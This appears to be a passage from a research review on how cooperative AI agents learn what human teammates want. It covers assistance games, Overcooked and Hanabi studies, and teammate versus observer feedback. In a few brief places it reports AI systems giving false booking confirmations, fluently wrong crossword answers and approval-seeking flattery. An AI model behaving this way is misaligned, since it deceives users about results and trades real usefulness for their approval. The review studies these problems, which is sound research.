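An agent can use all this evidence to learn the reward first and act on it later. Once it starts acting, it gets no more evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act on the average of the rewards it still considers possible. An assistance agent instead keeps learning while it helps, treating the person's actions as clues to their goal. Shah and colleagues argue for this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

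In the kitchen, an agent that learns before it acts might start by asking which soup the person wants. An assistance agent could instead fetch a clean dish, which either soup needs, and see what the person puts in the pot in the meantime. It needs to ask only if the answer would change what it does next. The person faces a related choice between the most informative action and the most useful one, which are not always the same. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* treats this trade-off as central and gives efficient methods by which both players can learn to manage it over many rounds.

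Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, each a different house the person may be building. Their assistant, AssistanceZero, plans ahead with a neural network that has four outputs. One suggests an action and another estimates its long-run value. The third gives a probability for each type of block at each location in the finished house, and the fourth predicts what the person will do next. The standard algorithm had failed because most of its early guesses about blocks were wrong and lowered the score.

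Sixteen people then each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They could see a blueprint, but the assistants couldn't. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human player's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

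The participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high. The person broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other blocks above it. A comparison of two clips could have shown that the person preferred lower walls, but the broken block also showed how high they should be.

The study doesn't show that a teammate's actions teach an agent more than comparisons would, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an assistant on comparisons. They argue that people would find it hard to judge single actions, such as moving left or up, which is a fair objection, but the usual loop compares whole segments. AssistanceZero also had an easier problem in one respect. It was trained on the assumption that the reward was always for completing some house, and it had plenty of examples, so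 it didn't have to learn other preferences, such as whether someone minds an assistant standing in the doorway.

The authors also expect assistance games to remove an incentive to deceive, since the assistant's training reward depends on the finished house rather than on the person's approval. This would help with the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues found. But it works only if someone can calculate the true reward during training, a requirement that preference-based methods were meant to avoid.

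The agent in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to increase the influence that the person's actions have on what happens, without guessing their goal. The method works in Overcooked and in simpler tests. Such an agent might keep both tomatoes and onions within the person's reach. It can't mistake the person's casual use of a tomato for a request, but it also can't finish the soup they want while they do something else, unless this happens to increase their influence.

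### Corrections and refusals

Corrections are useful partly because they show what the person wants instead. In *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026), 12 people stood beside a robot arm as it packed objects into a container. The robot first placed an object its own way. The person then corrected it, either by speaking to a program or by stopping the robot with a raised palm and guiding a human expert who controlled it remotely. The robot stored the correction as a relationship, such as 3 cm from the fragile object, and applied it again after someone had rearranged the other objects. For two of the three kinds of preference, corrections through the program led to results comparable to the expert's. The program accepted only a small set of phrases, so these results are weak evidence about corrections in free conversation.

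A person's actions can also reveal which jobs they want for themselves, a preference that mattered to the person unloading the dishwasher in Zhao's example. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches the person's hands and takes on jobs that don't get in the person's way. If the person picks up a screwdriver, the robot avoids every job that involves the screwdriver or the drawer it belongs in. The robot gives each job a score and picks the available job with the lowest score. A spoken request for the robot to do a job divides that job's score by 100, and a request to keep the job multiplies it by 100. An experiment with 14 people suggested that this approach made collaboration intuitive without adding to their perceived workload. The robot follows these preferences during the session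 but doesn't learn a lasting reward from them.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, did try to learn a reward, from whether people took an agent's advice. The team searched a simulated town for threats. At each site, the agent recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took time, or going in without it, which risked injury. The reward was

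$$R = -w_h \times \text{health lost} - w_c \times \text{time lost}$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the agent had only one number to learn. The difficulty is that people may accept advice because they trust the agent, not because they agree with it. The model therefore assumes that a person with trust $t$ follows the advice automatically with probability $t$. Otherwise they make up their own mind and choose the recommended action with probability $q$, which depends on their weights:

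$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1-t)\,q$$

Suppose the agent recommends the armoured robot. When deciding for themselves, someone who cares mostly about health would choose it 90% of the time, and someone who cares mostly about time would choose it 20% of the time. The agent thinks both types are equally likely, and trust is 0.8. If the person accepts, the probability that they care mostly about health rises only from 50% to 54%. If they refuse, it falls to 11%. A trusted agent therefore learns much more from a refusal than from an acceptance.

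Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 sites. In one mission the agent kept its own weights and assumed that the person shared them. In another it learned the person's weights but used them only to predict what the person would do. In the third it adopted the learned weights as its own. Trust after the mission was significantly higher with the third agent than with either of the others, and people agreed with its recommendations most often.

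The result suggests that an agent needs to act on what its teammate wants as well as understand it. But the study was small, and the fixed weights may have been easy to beat because they came from a neutral starting assumption rather than data about people. More trust also doesn't mean better decisions, since an agent that adopts a person's priorities will give advice they agree with even if those priorities are unwise.

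### Feedback in the middle of a job

A teammate can still give explicit labels, but now has other work to do. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) looked for studies in which a robot learned from real people and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. Of 199 records published from 2020 to 2025, only 20 qualified. Most were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Many measured how much feedback people gave or how satisfied they were, but only one measured trust and one measured whether people felt safe.

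The researchers then tested who should decide when people give feedback. In virtual reality, participants sorted objects in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones away. Its route crossed those of two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could give this feedback whenever they liked, while the other had to give it after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

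The analysis included 44 people:

| | Volunteered feedback | Prompted feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Mean number of labels | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of positive labels | 78% | 93% |

The prompts produced many more labels without a detectable increase in mental workload. But the volunteered labels much more closely matched how safe people said they had felt. There was also weak evidence that the volunteered labels were more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting the participant in the previous five seconds. A person who chooses when to speak can react to a near miss, while a prompt may come after an uneventful delivery.

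Coroiu and colleagues give two reasons why the prompted labels may have been so positive. The prompt appeared just as the robot had finished a job, which may have put people in a generous mood. The word "sufficient" was also ambiguous, because the robot stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always sufficient to avoid a collision, even if it felt too close. The wording affected both groups but the timing affected only the prompted one, so prompts at random moments might have worked better.

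A weakness of volunteered feedback is that some people give none. Four more participants completed the experiment but gave no labels, and the researchers excluded them. An agent in a real workshop would still have to work with such people, and it can't tell whether they are satisfied or just busy. Even a thumbs-down is ambiguous if people judge a robot against its usual behaviour, as the trainers of the virtual dog seemed to.

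The safety questionnaire came at the end and gave one score per person, so the main result shows that people who felt less safe gave more negative volunteered labels. It doesn't show that each label marked the right moment. The robot didn't learn from the feedback during the experiment. Five well-timed labels may tell us more about how a person feels than nine badly timed ones, but nobody has yet trained a robot on each kind to see which one keeps a better distance.

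## Do people who work with an agent judge it as people who watch it do?

A busy teammate gives few labels. The people who volunteered feedback in Coroiu's virtual workshop gave about five each, while Christiano's contractors answered a question every few seconds. Filming the teamwork and paying other people to judge the clips could produce more labels. In *Designing for Difference* (2025), Livanec, Londoño and colleagues did something similar, asking 112 people to rate videos of a person unpacking a shopping basket with a robot, played by a human in a full-body suit. They did this partly to find criteria for training real robots. Viewers preferred scenes in which the robot put items into the person's hand. The ratings came only from viewers, though, and someone who had to take those items might have objected to a handover that looked smooth on video.

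Observers' labels can replace a teammate's only if observers and teammates would usually pick the same clip. They may disagree because they see different things, which a better camera might fix. They may also disagree because they care about different parts of what they both see, which a better camera won't fix.

### What each judge can see

Suppose a camera covers only the agent's half of the kitchen and stops before anyone serves the soup. The observer can see which soup the agent makes but not which one its partner makes. If they think the partner is equally likely to make either, the tomato clip is worth 5 to them on average and the onion clip 4, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they choose tomato 73% of the time. But if the partner always makes onion, the tomato clip is worth 0 and the onion clip 8. With more labels from the same camera, the program's estimate will still wrongly favor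 tomato, with less uncertainty.

The partner knows which soup they are making, but can miss things too. A cook bent over a pot may not notice that the agent has fetched a dish and left it within reach. Overcooked is unusual because players see the whole kitchen from above, as an observer would. Any difference in how players and observers judge the agent there would have to come from taking part.

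Two experiments with robots show how much viewpoint alone can affect people's judgements. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people a robot passing through two groups of pedestrians. Everyone saw the same paths from above, through the eyes of the nearest pedestrian, and through the eyes of one farther away. The robot came within 0.95 metres of the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 metres of the other. On a 7-point scale, people rated the robot's disturbance at 2.7 when they saw it as the nearest pedestrian and 2.3 when they saw it from above, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Ratings of how sociable it seemed did not differ significantly between these two views.

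In one version, the robot also slowed down and nodded. This raised its sociability rating from 3.5 to 4.5 for the nearest pedestrian, but people who watched from above rated it 4.0 with or without the nod. The study is small, so the size of this difference is uncertain. If it holds, a robot that learned from ratings of overhead clips would not learn to nod.

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, collected actual preference labels. Each of 31 people judged the same 25 pairs of robot paths in three ways: standing in the scene in virtual reality, on video from above, and on video from a standing person's position. Their answers in virtual reality matched their answers to the overhead video 69% of the time. That sounds low, but the two kinds of video matched each other only 67% of the time, and nobody judged a pair twice in the same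 format. Someone who picks their usual favourite 81% of the time, whatever the format, would also agree with themselves 69% of the time. Much of the disagreement could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

The robots that de Heuvel and colleagues trained on these labels behaved differently. At its closest, the robot trained on virtual-reality labels was on average 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on overhead labels. The average was 1.25 metres for a robot with no preference training, so training on overhead labels seems to have brought the robot slightly closer to people. These gaps of 13 and 5 centimetres could be partly due to chance in training.

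In both studies, people only watched. The results are a good reason to film from where the teammate stands, but they can't show whether having a task changes someone's judgement.

### The same work, from inside and outside

To find out, researchers would have to show participants and outsiders the same interaction and ask both the same question. Few studies do anything close to this. Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, developed a scale for outsiders to rate how much someone enjoys talking to a robot. They tested it on conversations with 25 older adults, who also reported their own enjoyment. They found moderate to good alignment on the scale, and in some cases the outside ratings and people's own reports disagreed.

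Irfan and colleagues describe an earlier project whose results are more worrying for anyone who wants to train on observers' labels. Three annotators rated phone calls in which people asked an automated system about bus times. The researchers then fitted a program to those ratings, much as one would fit a reward model. Its scores correlated highly with the annotators' ratings but not with the callers' own satisfaction. Anyone who tested the program in the usual way, on new labels from the same annotators, would have judged it a success.

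The recordings may contain more than annotators notice. In another study that Irfan and colleagues cite, 60 people talked to a virtual character, and a program that combined several kinds of signal estimated their overall satisfaction better than outside annotators did. So observers' labels might fail even where a model trained on participants' own ratings of the same recordings would succeed.

Language models provide a larger comparison, though a less direct one. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, had 39 people edit news summaries written by four language models. Another 18 people, who had not used the models, rated a sample of the unedited summaries. The two groups favoured different versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time:

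| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| **Editors:** how helpful the model was (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| **Editors:** average edit distance, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| **Outsiders:** summaries consistent with the article | 65% | 89% |
| **Outsiders:** relevance (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| **Outsiders:** coherence (1 to 5) | 4.70 | 4.51 |

TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the articles. A copied sentence is nearly always consistent with its source, so outsiders had good reason to rate it highly, but an editor may still have a lot of work to do on it. Both groups could be right, because they were answering different questions. The editors also rated each summary for consistency, relevance and coherence, and it would be fairer to compare those ratings with the outsiders' ratings.

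The editors also had information that the outsiders lacked. Each editor worked through ten articles, and the model received their earlier edits as examples. Over the session, they changed less and less of what TextDavinci wrote and more and more of what TextBabbage wrote. An outsider who rates one summary at a time can't see that a model is learning what its user wants. Similarly, an agent waiting by the counter in a two-second clip of a kitchen would look idle to a judge who didn't know it had learned to wait there for this cook.

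None of these studies isolates the effect of taking part, but an experiment in Overcooked could. After a game, each player would judge pairs of clips from it, then judge some of the pairs again the next day. Outsiders would judge the same clips from the same view. If players disagreed with outsiders more than with their own earlier judgments, taking part would be the likely reason. Players could also judge clips of other people's games, to test whether having used the agent is enough to change their judgments or whether they must also be in the clip.

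### When the person doing the work is wrong

When users and observers disagree, the users are sometimes the ones who are wrong. In another of Lee's tasks, 350 people solved crosswords with help from a language model. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one. On another puzzle, people did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model gave false answers so fluently that people took them for help. An observer who had the solution would have noticed that those answers were false.

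In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap among programmers. They randomly assigned 243 people to write code with one of seven language models or with none. Some models suggested code as the person typed, while others answered questions in a chat window. The models received the task description only if the programmer typed it in.

Mozannar and colleagues recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, which companies can easily collect as signs of preference. These measures correlated with how helpful people thought the model was, but not with how well people did on the tasks. Scores on standard programming tests, which involve no user, predicted performance better. Models with higher scores generally helped people finish tasks faster, although a large gap in scores did not always mean a large gap in speed.

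The preferences came from the people doing the work, so this doesn't compare participants with observers. It does show that participants' preferences can be a worse guide than an outside measure if the aim is to get more done. Lee's study contains an exception, where the outside test was misleading. TextBabbage was the worst of four models at answering nutrition questions on its own but tied for best as a person's assistant. There were only six nutrition questions, though, so that could easily be luck.

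### What people want from a teammate

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examines what besides the score could explain how people rate a partner. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, and may communicate only through a few permitted hints. Together they try to stack the cards in order, for up to 25 points.

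The researchers first had agents play each other and measured their behaviour. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, and rated both on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding. Most of the questions came from Hoffman's 2019 work on measuring how fluently people and robots collaborate. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings, with and without an agent that played at random:

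| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of its actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Coordination between the players' actions | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

With the random agent excluded, the score people achieved with their partner accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. The variety of the agent's actions accounts for 9%, but it would make a bad training reward. An agent that maximised variety would play like the random agent, which had the most varied actions and the lowest ratings.

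The coordination measure's lead is also less secure than it looks, because Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to it and straight lines to the others, and a curve can fit data more closely than a line. Measures taken from games between agents also have only one average value per agent, so there are just eight values to compare with the ratings, however many people give them. With so few values, several measures could match the ratings by chance.

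The evidence about blunders is more convincing, because people reported them as they happened, by pressing a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent should have known that the card wouldn't fit. Such moves were rare in the games between agents. Siu and colleagues point out that a good long-term move can also look like a blunder, and suggest that the agent avoid such moves or that someone explain them in advance.

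The target-catching experiment by Mayer and colleagues shows more specifically what annoys people. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two agents a person would choose, with a weighted sum of features in place of each agent's return. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect, but people preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets the person was already chasing.

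Together, these measures predicted 62% of choices, not far above chance. People's own ratings, such as whether the agent understood their intentions, predicted more than 80%. This is partly to be expected, because someone who has just called one agent a better teammate will probably choose it. Still, the result suggests that scores and collisions leave out much of what people respond to.

People also like to control the agent they work with. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played Overcooked with an agent whose habits could be changed. During training, the agent had received extra rewards or penalties for delivering dishes and for putting onions in the pot. The weights on these varied from game to game and were part of the agent's input, so it learned a different style for each combination. In some rounds, people chose whether to encourage or discourage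 each habit. In others, the program chose the settings and either displayed or hid them.

On a 21-point scale, people rated the agent 0.94 points more effective and 0.83 points more enjoyable when they had chosen its settings than when they could only see them. These differences remain after controlling for the score and for how closely people thought the agent had followed its settings. Each extra soup raised the same ratings by about 0.64 points, so choosing the settings had roughly the same effect as one and a half extra soups. Choosing the settings made no difference to how predictable people found the agent.

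People still seem to care about results when agents clearly differ in score. The teams in Mayer's study scored about equally well with most of the agents, so people had little difference in results to judge. Adding a hopeless partner to the Hanabi data raised the correlation with score from 0.20 to 0.35. In an earlier experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, 59 people compared two agents in five kitchens. In the four kitchens where one agent clearly led to higher scores, most people preferred it.

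### What a reward model would learn

None of these three studies had outsiders judge the same games. They show that the score is a poor substitute for a teammate's opinion, but an attentive observer might notice many of the faults that a teammate does. For example, when an agent takes a target that its teammate is chasing, the event is visible on video, and a reward model can detect it if its inputs include both players' actions.

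The person's control over the agent is harder to capture. Two clips can show identical movements even though the person chose the agent's settings in one and had to accept them in the other. An observer cannot tell the clips apart. A reward model that scores only states and actions cannot distinguish them either, even if teammates provide all its labels, unless the program also records who chose the settings.

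Mixing labels from observers and teammates can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose one agent helps the team earn 10 points but takes three onions that its human teammate was reaching for. Another helps the team earn 9 and takes none. Observers who judge by the score choose the first agent 73% of the time. A teammate who minds each onion taken as much as a lost point values the two games at 7 and 9, and chooses the first agent only 12% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled labels will score the first agent higher unless more than 38% of the labels come from teammates. Since observers' labels are cheaper, they will probably be the majority.

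It may be better to keep the observers' and teammates' answers separate. The program could learn most of the reward from observers, then use a smaller number of teammates' answers to estimate how much each snatched onion matters. This adds only one number to estimate, but someone has to think of snatched onions first, and preference learning was supposed to save designers from listing everything that matters.

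### Whose judgement should count?

A good objection to relying on teammates' labels at all is that people may like a partner who flatters them, lets them win or gives them the interesting jobs, and get less done as a result. The crossword solvers and programmers were poor judges of how much help they were getting, and an agent trained on their approval might become more pleasant without becoming more useful.

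McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment shows how this can happen when people choose for themselves. Before their last round in each kitchen, participants who picked the controllable agent also picked its settings. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one habit and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner over a higher score. But participants earned a bonus for every soup and had tried the controls in only three rounds, so they may not have known which settings were best.

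An agent can be popular and also get good results, as the one that avoided people's targets in Mayer's study did. Popularity can also affect results, because an agent that people refuse to work with contributes nothing, however well it scores in tests.

When the score and the teammate's preferences conflict, collecting more labels can't settle which should take priority. If two people are cooking for fun, the score is only a rough guide to what they want, and a slower, more considerate agent is better. If they are cooking for a restaurant, the customers' interests matter as well as the cook's enjoyment. The Cooperation Game avoids the question by defining the goal as what the teammate prefers. A restaurant would have to decide how many soups to give up for a happier cook, and the cook can't give an informed opinion on that without knowing how many fewer soups their favourite settings produce.

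## Who can stand in for the person during training?

An observer can answer all of an agent's questions in an afternoon, but a teammate would also have to act while the agent practises. Yu and colleagues trained each of their Overcooked policies for 100 million steps. 300 steps lasted a minute in the online games that Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. At that speed, a person would have to play for about 5,600 hours, or 2.7 years of 40-hour weeks, to train one agent.

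Something else therefore has to stand in for the person during most of training. A simulated teacher can't, because it only labels clips. Random actions are also a poor substitute, since Bhambri's agents did badly when these replaced the human's actions. Researchers have built better stand-ins from recordings of people, simulated cooks trained without people, and language models instructed to behave like users.

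### Copying recorded play

The most direct substitute is a copy of the person. Carroll, Shah and colleagues used one in their 2019 Overcooked experiments, and Strouse and colleagues later did the same. Two people play together while a program records every state and action. The program then fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, a method called behavioural cloning. This policy plays one of the two cooks, and the agent practises with it for as long as necessary.

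Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a practice partner and the other half to build a separate imitation for testing. The recordings took about 100 minutes of play at the speed above, roughly as long as answering 1,400 comparisons, though they needed two people at a time. The researchers call this kind of data expensive, and it would be for cars or factory robots.

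A policy trained to imitate many people can lose what makes each of them predictable. Suppose half of the recorded cooks always make tomato soup and the other half always make onion. A policy that sees only the current state, and not who is playing, learns to make each soup half the time. An agent trained with this policy as its partner does best by always making tomato. Over ten rounds with the real cooks, it earns 100 with the first kind and nothing with the second, an average of 50. An agent that had practised with both kinds separately could try tomato once and then match its partner, for an average of 86.

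Yu and colleagues found a related weakness in the 2019 work's imitations, which covered only a narrow part of the ways people play. The imitations are also fixed. They can't learn during a game, as a person might, that the agent always takes the left-hand pot, so the agent gets no practice with a partner who adapts to it.

Even so, copying people helps. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play with several agents, and the agent that had practised with an imitation of a person led to more deliveries than one that had practised only with itself. It did not differ significantly in deliveries from an agent trained in a group of artificial cooks that learned together, but people preferred it to that agent. Practising with human-like partners may have given it habits that people liked but the score didn't measure.

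### A pool of artificial cooks

Strouse's own method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no recordings of people. It trains the agent with a partner pool, a set of artificial partners meant to prepare it for unfamiliar people. In the first stage, 32 cooks each learn the game by playing with copies of themselves. They differ only in the random starting values of their neural networks. The program saves three versions of each cook: one before any training, one when it has reached half its final score, and one at the end. In the second stage, the program freezes all 96 versions and trains a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game. The new agent has a memory, so it can work out during a game what kind of partner it has.

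The different cooks provide different conventions. When two players meet head-on, one pair may have learned to pass on the left and another on the right. The earlier versions provide different levels of skill at no extra cost, because the cooks pass through those levels anyway. To find out how much the earlier versions contributed, Strouse and colleagues left them out. They also tried varying the design of the partners' networks instead. The table shows the average number of soups per game:

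| Test partner | All three versions | Finished cooks only | Finished cooks with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar artificial cooks | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained cooks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The first row is the most surprising. Adding unskilled artificial partners more than doubled the agent's score with an imitation of people, although the agent had never practised with one. It also scored higher than the agent that had practised with another imitation. A third of the pool were untrained cooks, which act more or less at random. Random partners can therefore be useful in a mixture, although they are a poor substitute for people when the agent has no other partners.

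The 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in different kitchens, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Fictitious Co-Play led to the highest scores, and people preferred it to all the other agents. It also moved more than the others in every kitchen but one, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One-minute games are a good test of how an agent copes with a stranger, but they give the person little time to adapt to the agent.

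Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't try to infer what people want. A more complicated game might also need an unrealistically large pool. But a larger pool doesn't help if all the cooks learn the same thing. If two cooks start the soup game by choosing at random, tomato earns a higher reward on average, so both gradually learn to choose it. All 32 cooks could learn to prefer tomato, and the agent would never meet a skilled cook who insists on onion.

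### Partners with hidden preferences

The same thing happened in the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, but with the soups reversed. The agent kept putting onions in its partner's tomato soup. Yu and colleagues' solution, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some of the artificial partners preferences of their own.

They define a game in which the agent tries to maximise the ordinary task reward $R_t$, while its partner tries to maximise a hidden reward $R_w$ that only the partner can see. A solution is a Nash equilibrium in which each player maximises its own reward. If the partner in the soup game gets 3 hidden points for every onion soup it makes and nothing for anything else, it always makes onion soup. The agent then has to make onion soup too in order to score 8.

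This differs from the Cooperation Game, where the person's preferences define the reward for both players. Yu's agent never adopts its partner's preferences. It accommodates a tomato-lover because a mixed soup scores nothing. If a mixed soup scored as much as a pure one, the agent would lose nothing by putting onions in the tomato-lover's pot.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. If a person always does the same thing in the same situation, the hidden reward can give them a point each time they do it. If they act partly at random, a hidden reward of zero works, because every policy is then equally good. A second result is that, with a suitable mixture of hidden rewards, an agent trained with the resulting partners does almost as well with the real population as any agent could.

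Both results cover only people who do not adapt. Someone who makes onion soup until the agent has refused twice, and then switches to tomato, may act differently in two kitchens that look exactly the same, because their behaviour depends on what happened earlier. No policy of the kind in the proof describes such a person. The results also guarantee only that a suitable mixture exists, and a designer still has to find it.

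To make the search manageable, Yu and colleagues assume that people care about events in the game:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2) = w^\top \phi(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ records which events occur at a step, such as picking up a dish, putting a tomato in the pot or serving a soup, and the weights in $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. A partner who loves tomatoes has a high weight on putting them in the pot, and one who enjoys leaving dishes on the counters has a high weight on doing that. The weights can represent a partner who wants the agent to keep its distance only if the designer includes distance in $\phi$.

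Training again has two stages. In the first, the program draws 36 sets of weights at random and trains a partner for each, together with an agent that plays alongside it. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the program counts how often each event happens with each partner. It uses these counts to pick 18 partners one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most variety to the set. It then adds 18 partners trained on the ordinary score. In the second stage, the final agent practises with partners drawn from this pool of 36 and learns from the ordinary score.

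The choice of partners matters because duplicates take up practice time. When Yu and colleagues kept all 54 partners, the agent did much worse in two of the three kitchens where they tried this. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, which Yu and colleagues name as a major limitation. The 54 partners and the final agent each train for 100 million steps, for a total of 5.5 billion.

How much the method seems to help depends on who plays with the finished agent. The table compares its scores with those of Fictitious Co-Play and of MEP, a variant that rewards the pool for variety but gives every partner the ordinary score to maximise. Each kitchen has its own scale, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

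| Test partner and kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people, Counter Circuit | 95.9 | 108.8 | 107.4 |
| Program that only puts tomatoes in the pot, Distant Tomato | 15.6 | 20.1 | 277.9 |
| People who preferred onions, Distant Tomato | 343.7 | 325.1 | 340.3 |
| People, Many Orders | 316.8 | 320.6 | 382.5 |

Hidden preferences made a very large difference when the partner was the tomato program. That program was not in the training pool, but Yu and colleagues had included tomato placement among the events, so the pool probably contained a similar one. When the partner was the imitation of people, the new method did no better than MEP. This is weak evidence against the method, because the imitation has a narrow range of habits and can't show whether an agent copes with unusual ones.

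The best evidence comes from 60 volunteers, divided into five groups with one kitchen each. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were. Yu and colleagues then asked them to score as highly as possible. This order was sensible because people trying to score highly may drop their own preferences and adapt to the agent. In free play, people clearly preferred the agent trained with hidden preferences.

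When people played for points, all the agents scored about the same in the two simplest kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the new agent scored significantly higher and was better at passing onions across the central counter. In Distant Tomato, it correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot 1.41 times per game on average, while the other three agents never did. It also put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times per game, about half as often as the others. Preparing the agent for people who prefer tomatoes therefore did little to worsen its play with people who preferred onions.

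### More varied pools

Later methods vary the partners in other ways. McDonald and Gonzalez changed the rewards during training to give their agent adjustable habits, which also simulated a diverse population of partners. In their comparison with 59 people, the less popular agent had trained only with itself. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* starts from recordings of artificial cooks and trains a network to summarise each cook's behaviour as a short list of numbers. New numbers produce new partners, so training isn't limited to the original cooks.

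*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the surroundings during training. Varying the surroundings addresses a different weakness, since an agent that has seen only one kitchen may learn where to stand there without learning how to work with others. To check whether the agent has an implicit model of its partner, the researchers have the agent predict the next state. They then compare the partner's predicted position with its actual position.

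Researchers still often test agents with imitations of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* reports scores with them in the five original kitchens, as does *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The latter trains an agent with 16 artificial cooks of different styles and skill levels, then tests it with an imitation and with 16 new cooks from the same training procedure. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but Yu's results show that they can miss a difference that people notice immediately.

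Even with a good pool of training partners, an agent still needs to learn about the person during play. Wang and colleagues' agent outscored three rivals by reading recordings of its recent games with each person, and one of those rivals had trained with hidden preferences.

### Adding a few recorded preferences

Strouse and colleagues suggested using human preference data to fine-tune an agent that has already learned to cooperate. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind, called ALIGN-GAP, for a single agent. It starts with an agent that plays a game well and with ten recorded episodes of someone playing it in the preferred style, for example cautiously or with a focus on collecting stars.

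The program pairs a clip from the recording with a clip of the agent's own play and labels the recording as better, so nobody has to compare them. It then fits a reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. This saves the person's time but changes what the labels mean. A person comparing the two clips could prefer the agent's, but the program always labels the recording as better, even where the recorded play is clumsy.

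Replacing the game's reward with the new one often ruined the agent's performance. In one version of Cheetah, where the preferred style put ten times the usual weight on moving forward, the recorded player scored 105 under the game's ordinary scoring. An agent fine-tuned directly on the reward model lost the ability to run and scored about 0.

ALIGN-GAP makes two changes. The first is to subtract a baseline:

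$$R_{cal}(\tau) = R_\phi(\tau) - R_\phi(\tau')$$

Here $\tau$ is a stretch of the agent's current behaviour, and $\tau'$ has the same states but the actions that the original agent would have chosen in them. The agent earns nothing for preferred behaviour that it had already learned, so the reward concentrates on what it still has to change. The second change is to introduce this reward gradually:

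$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r_{env} + \alpha R_{cal}$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over a million steps. Suppose the agent's old way of playing earns 10 from the game and 0 from the calibrated reward, while the preferred way earns 4 and 6. The preferred way becomes the better choice only when $\alpha$ passes 0.5, and by then the agent has had half a million steps to try it. With both changes, the Cheetah agent came within 1 point of the recorded player.

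In 17 of 21 combinations of game and style, ALIGN-GAP came closer to the recorded player's score than the other fine-tuning methods did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a similar score doesn't prove a similar style. For the 12 walking and running tasks, they also ranked the methods by the reward that defined each style, and ALIGN-GAP came first in ten.

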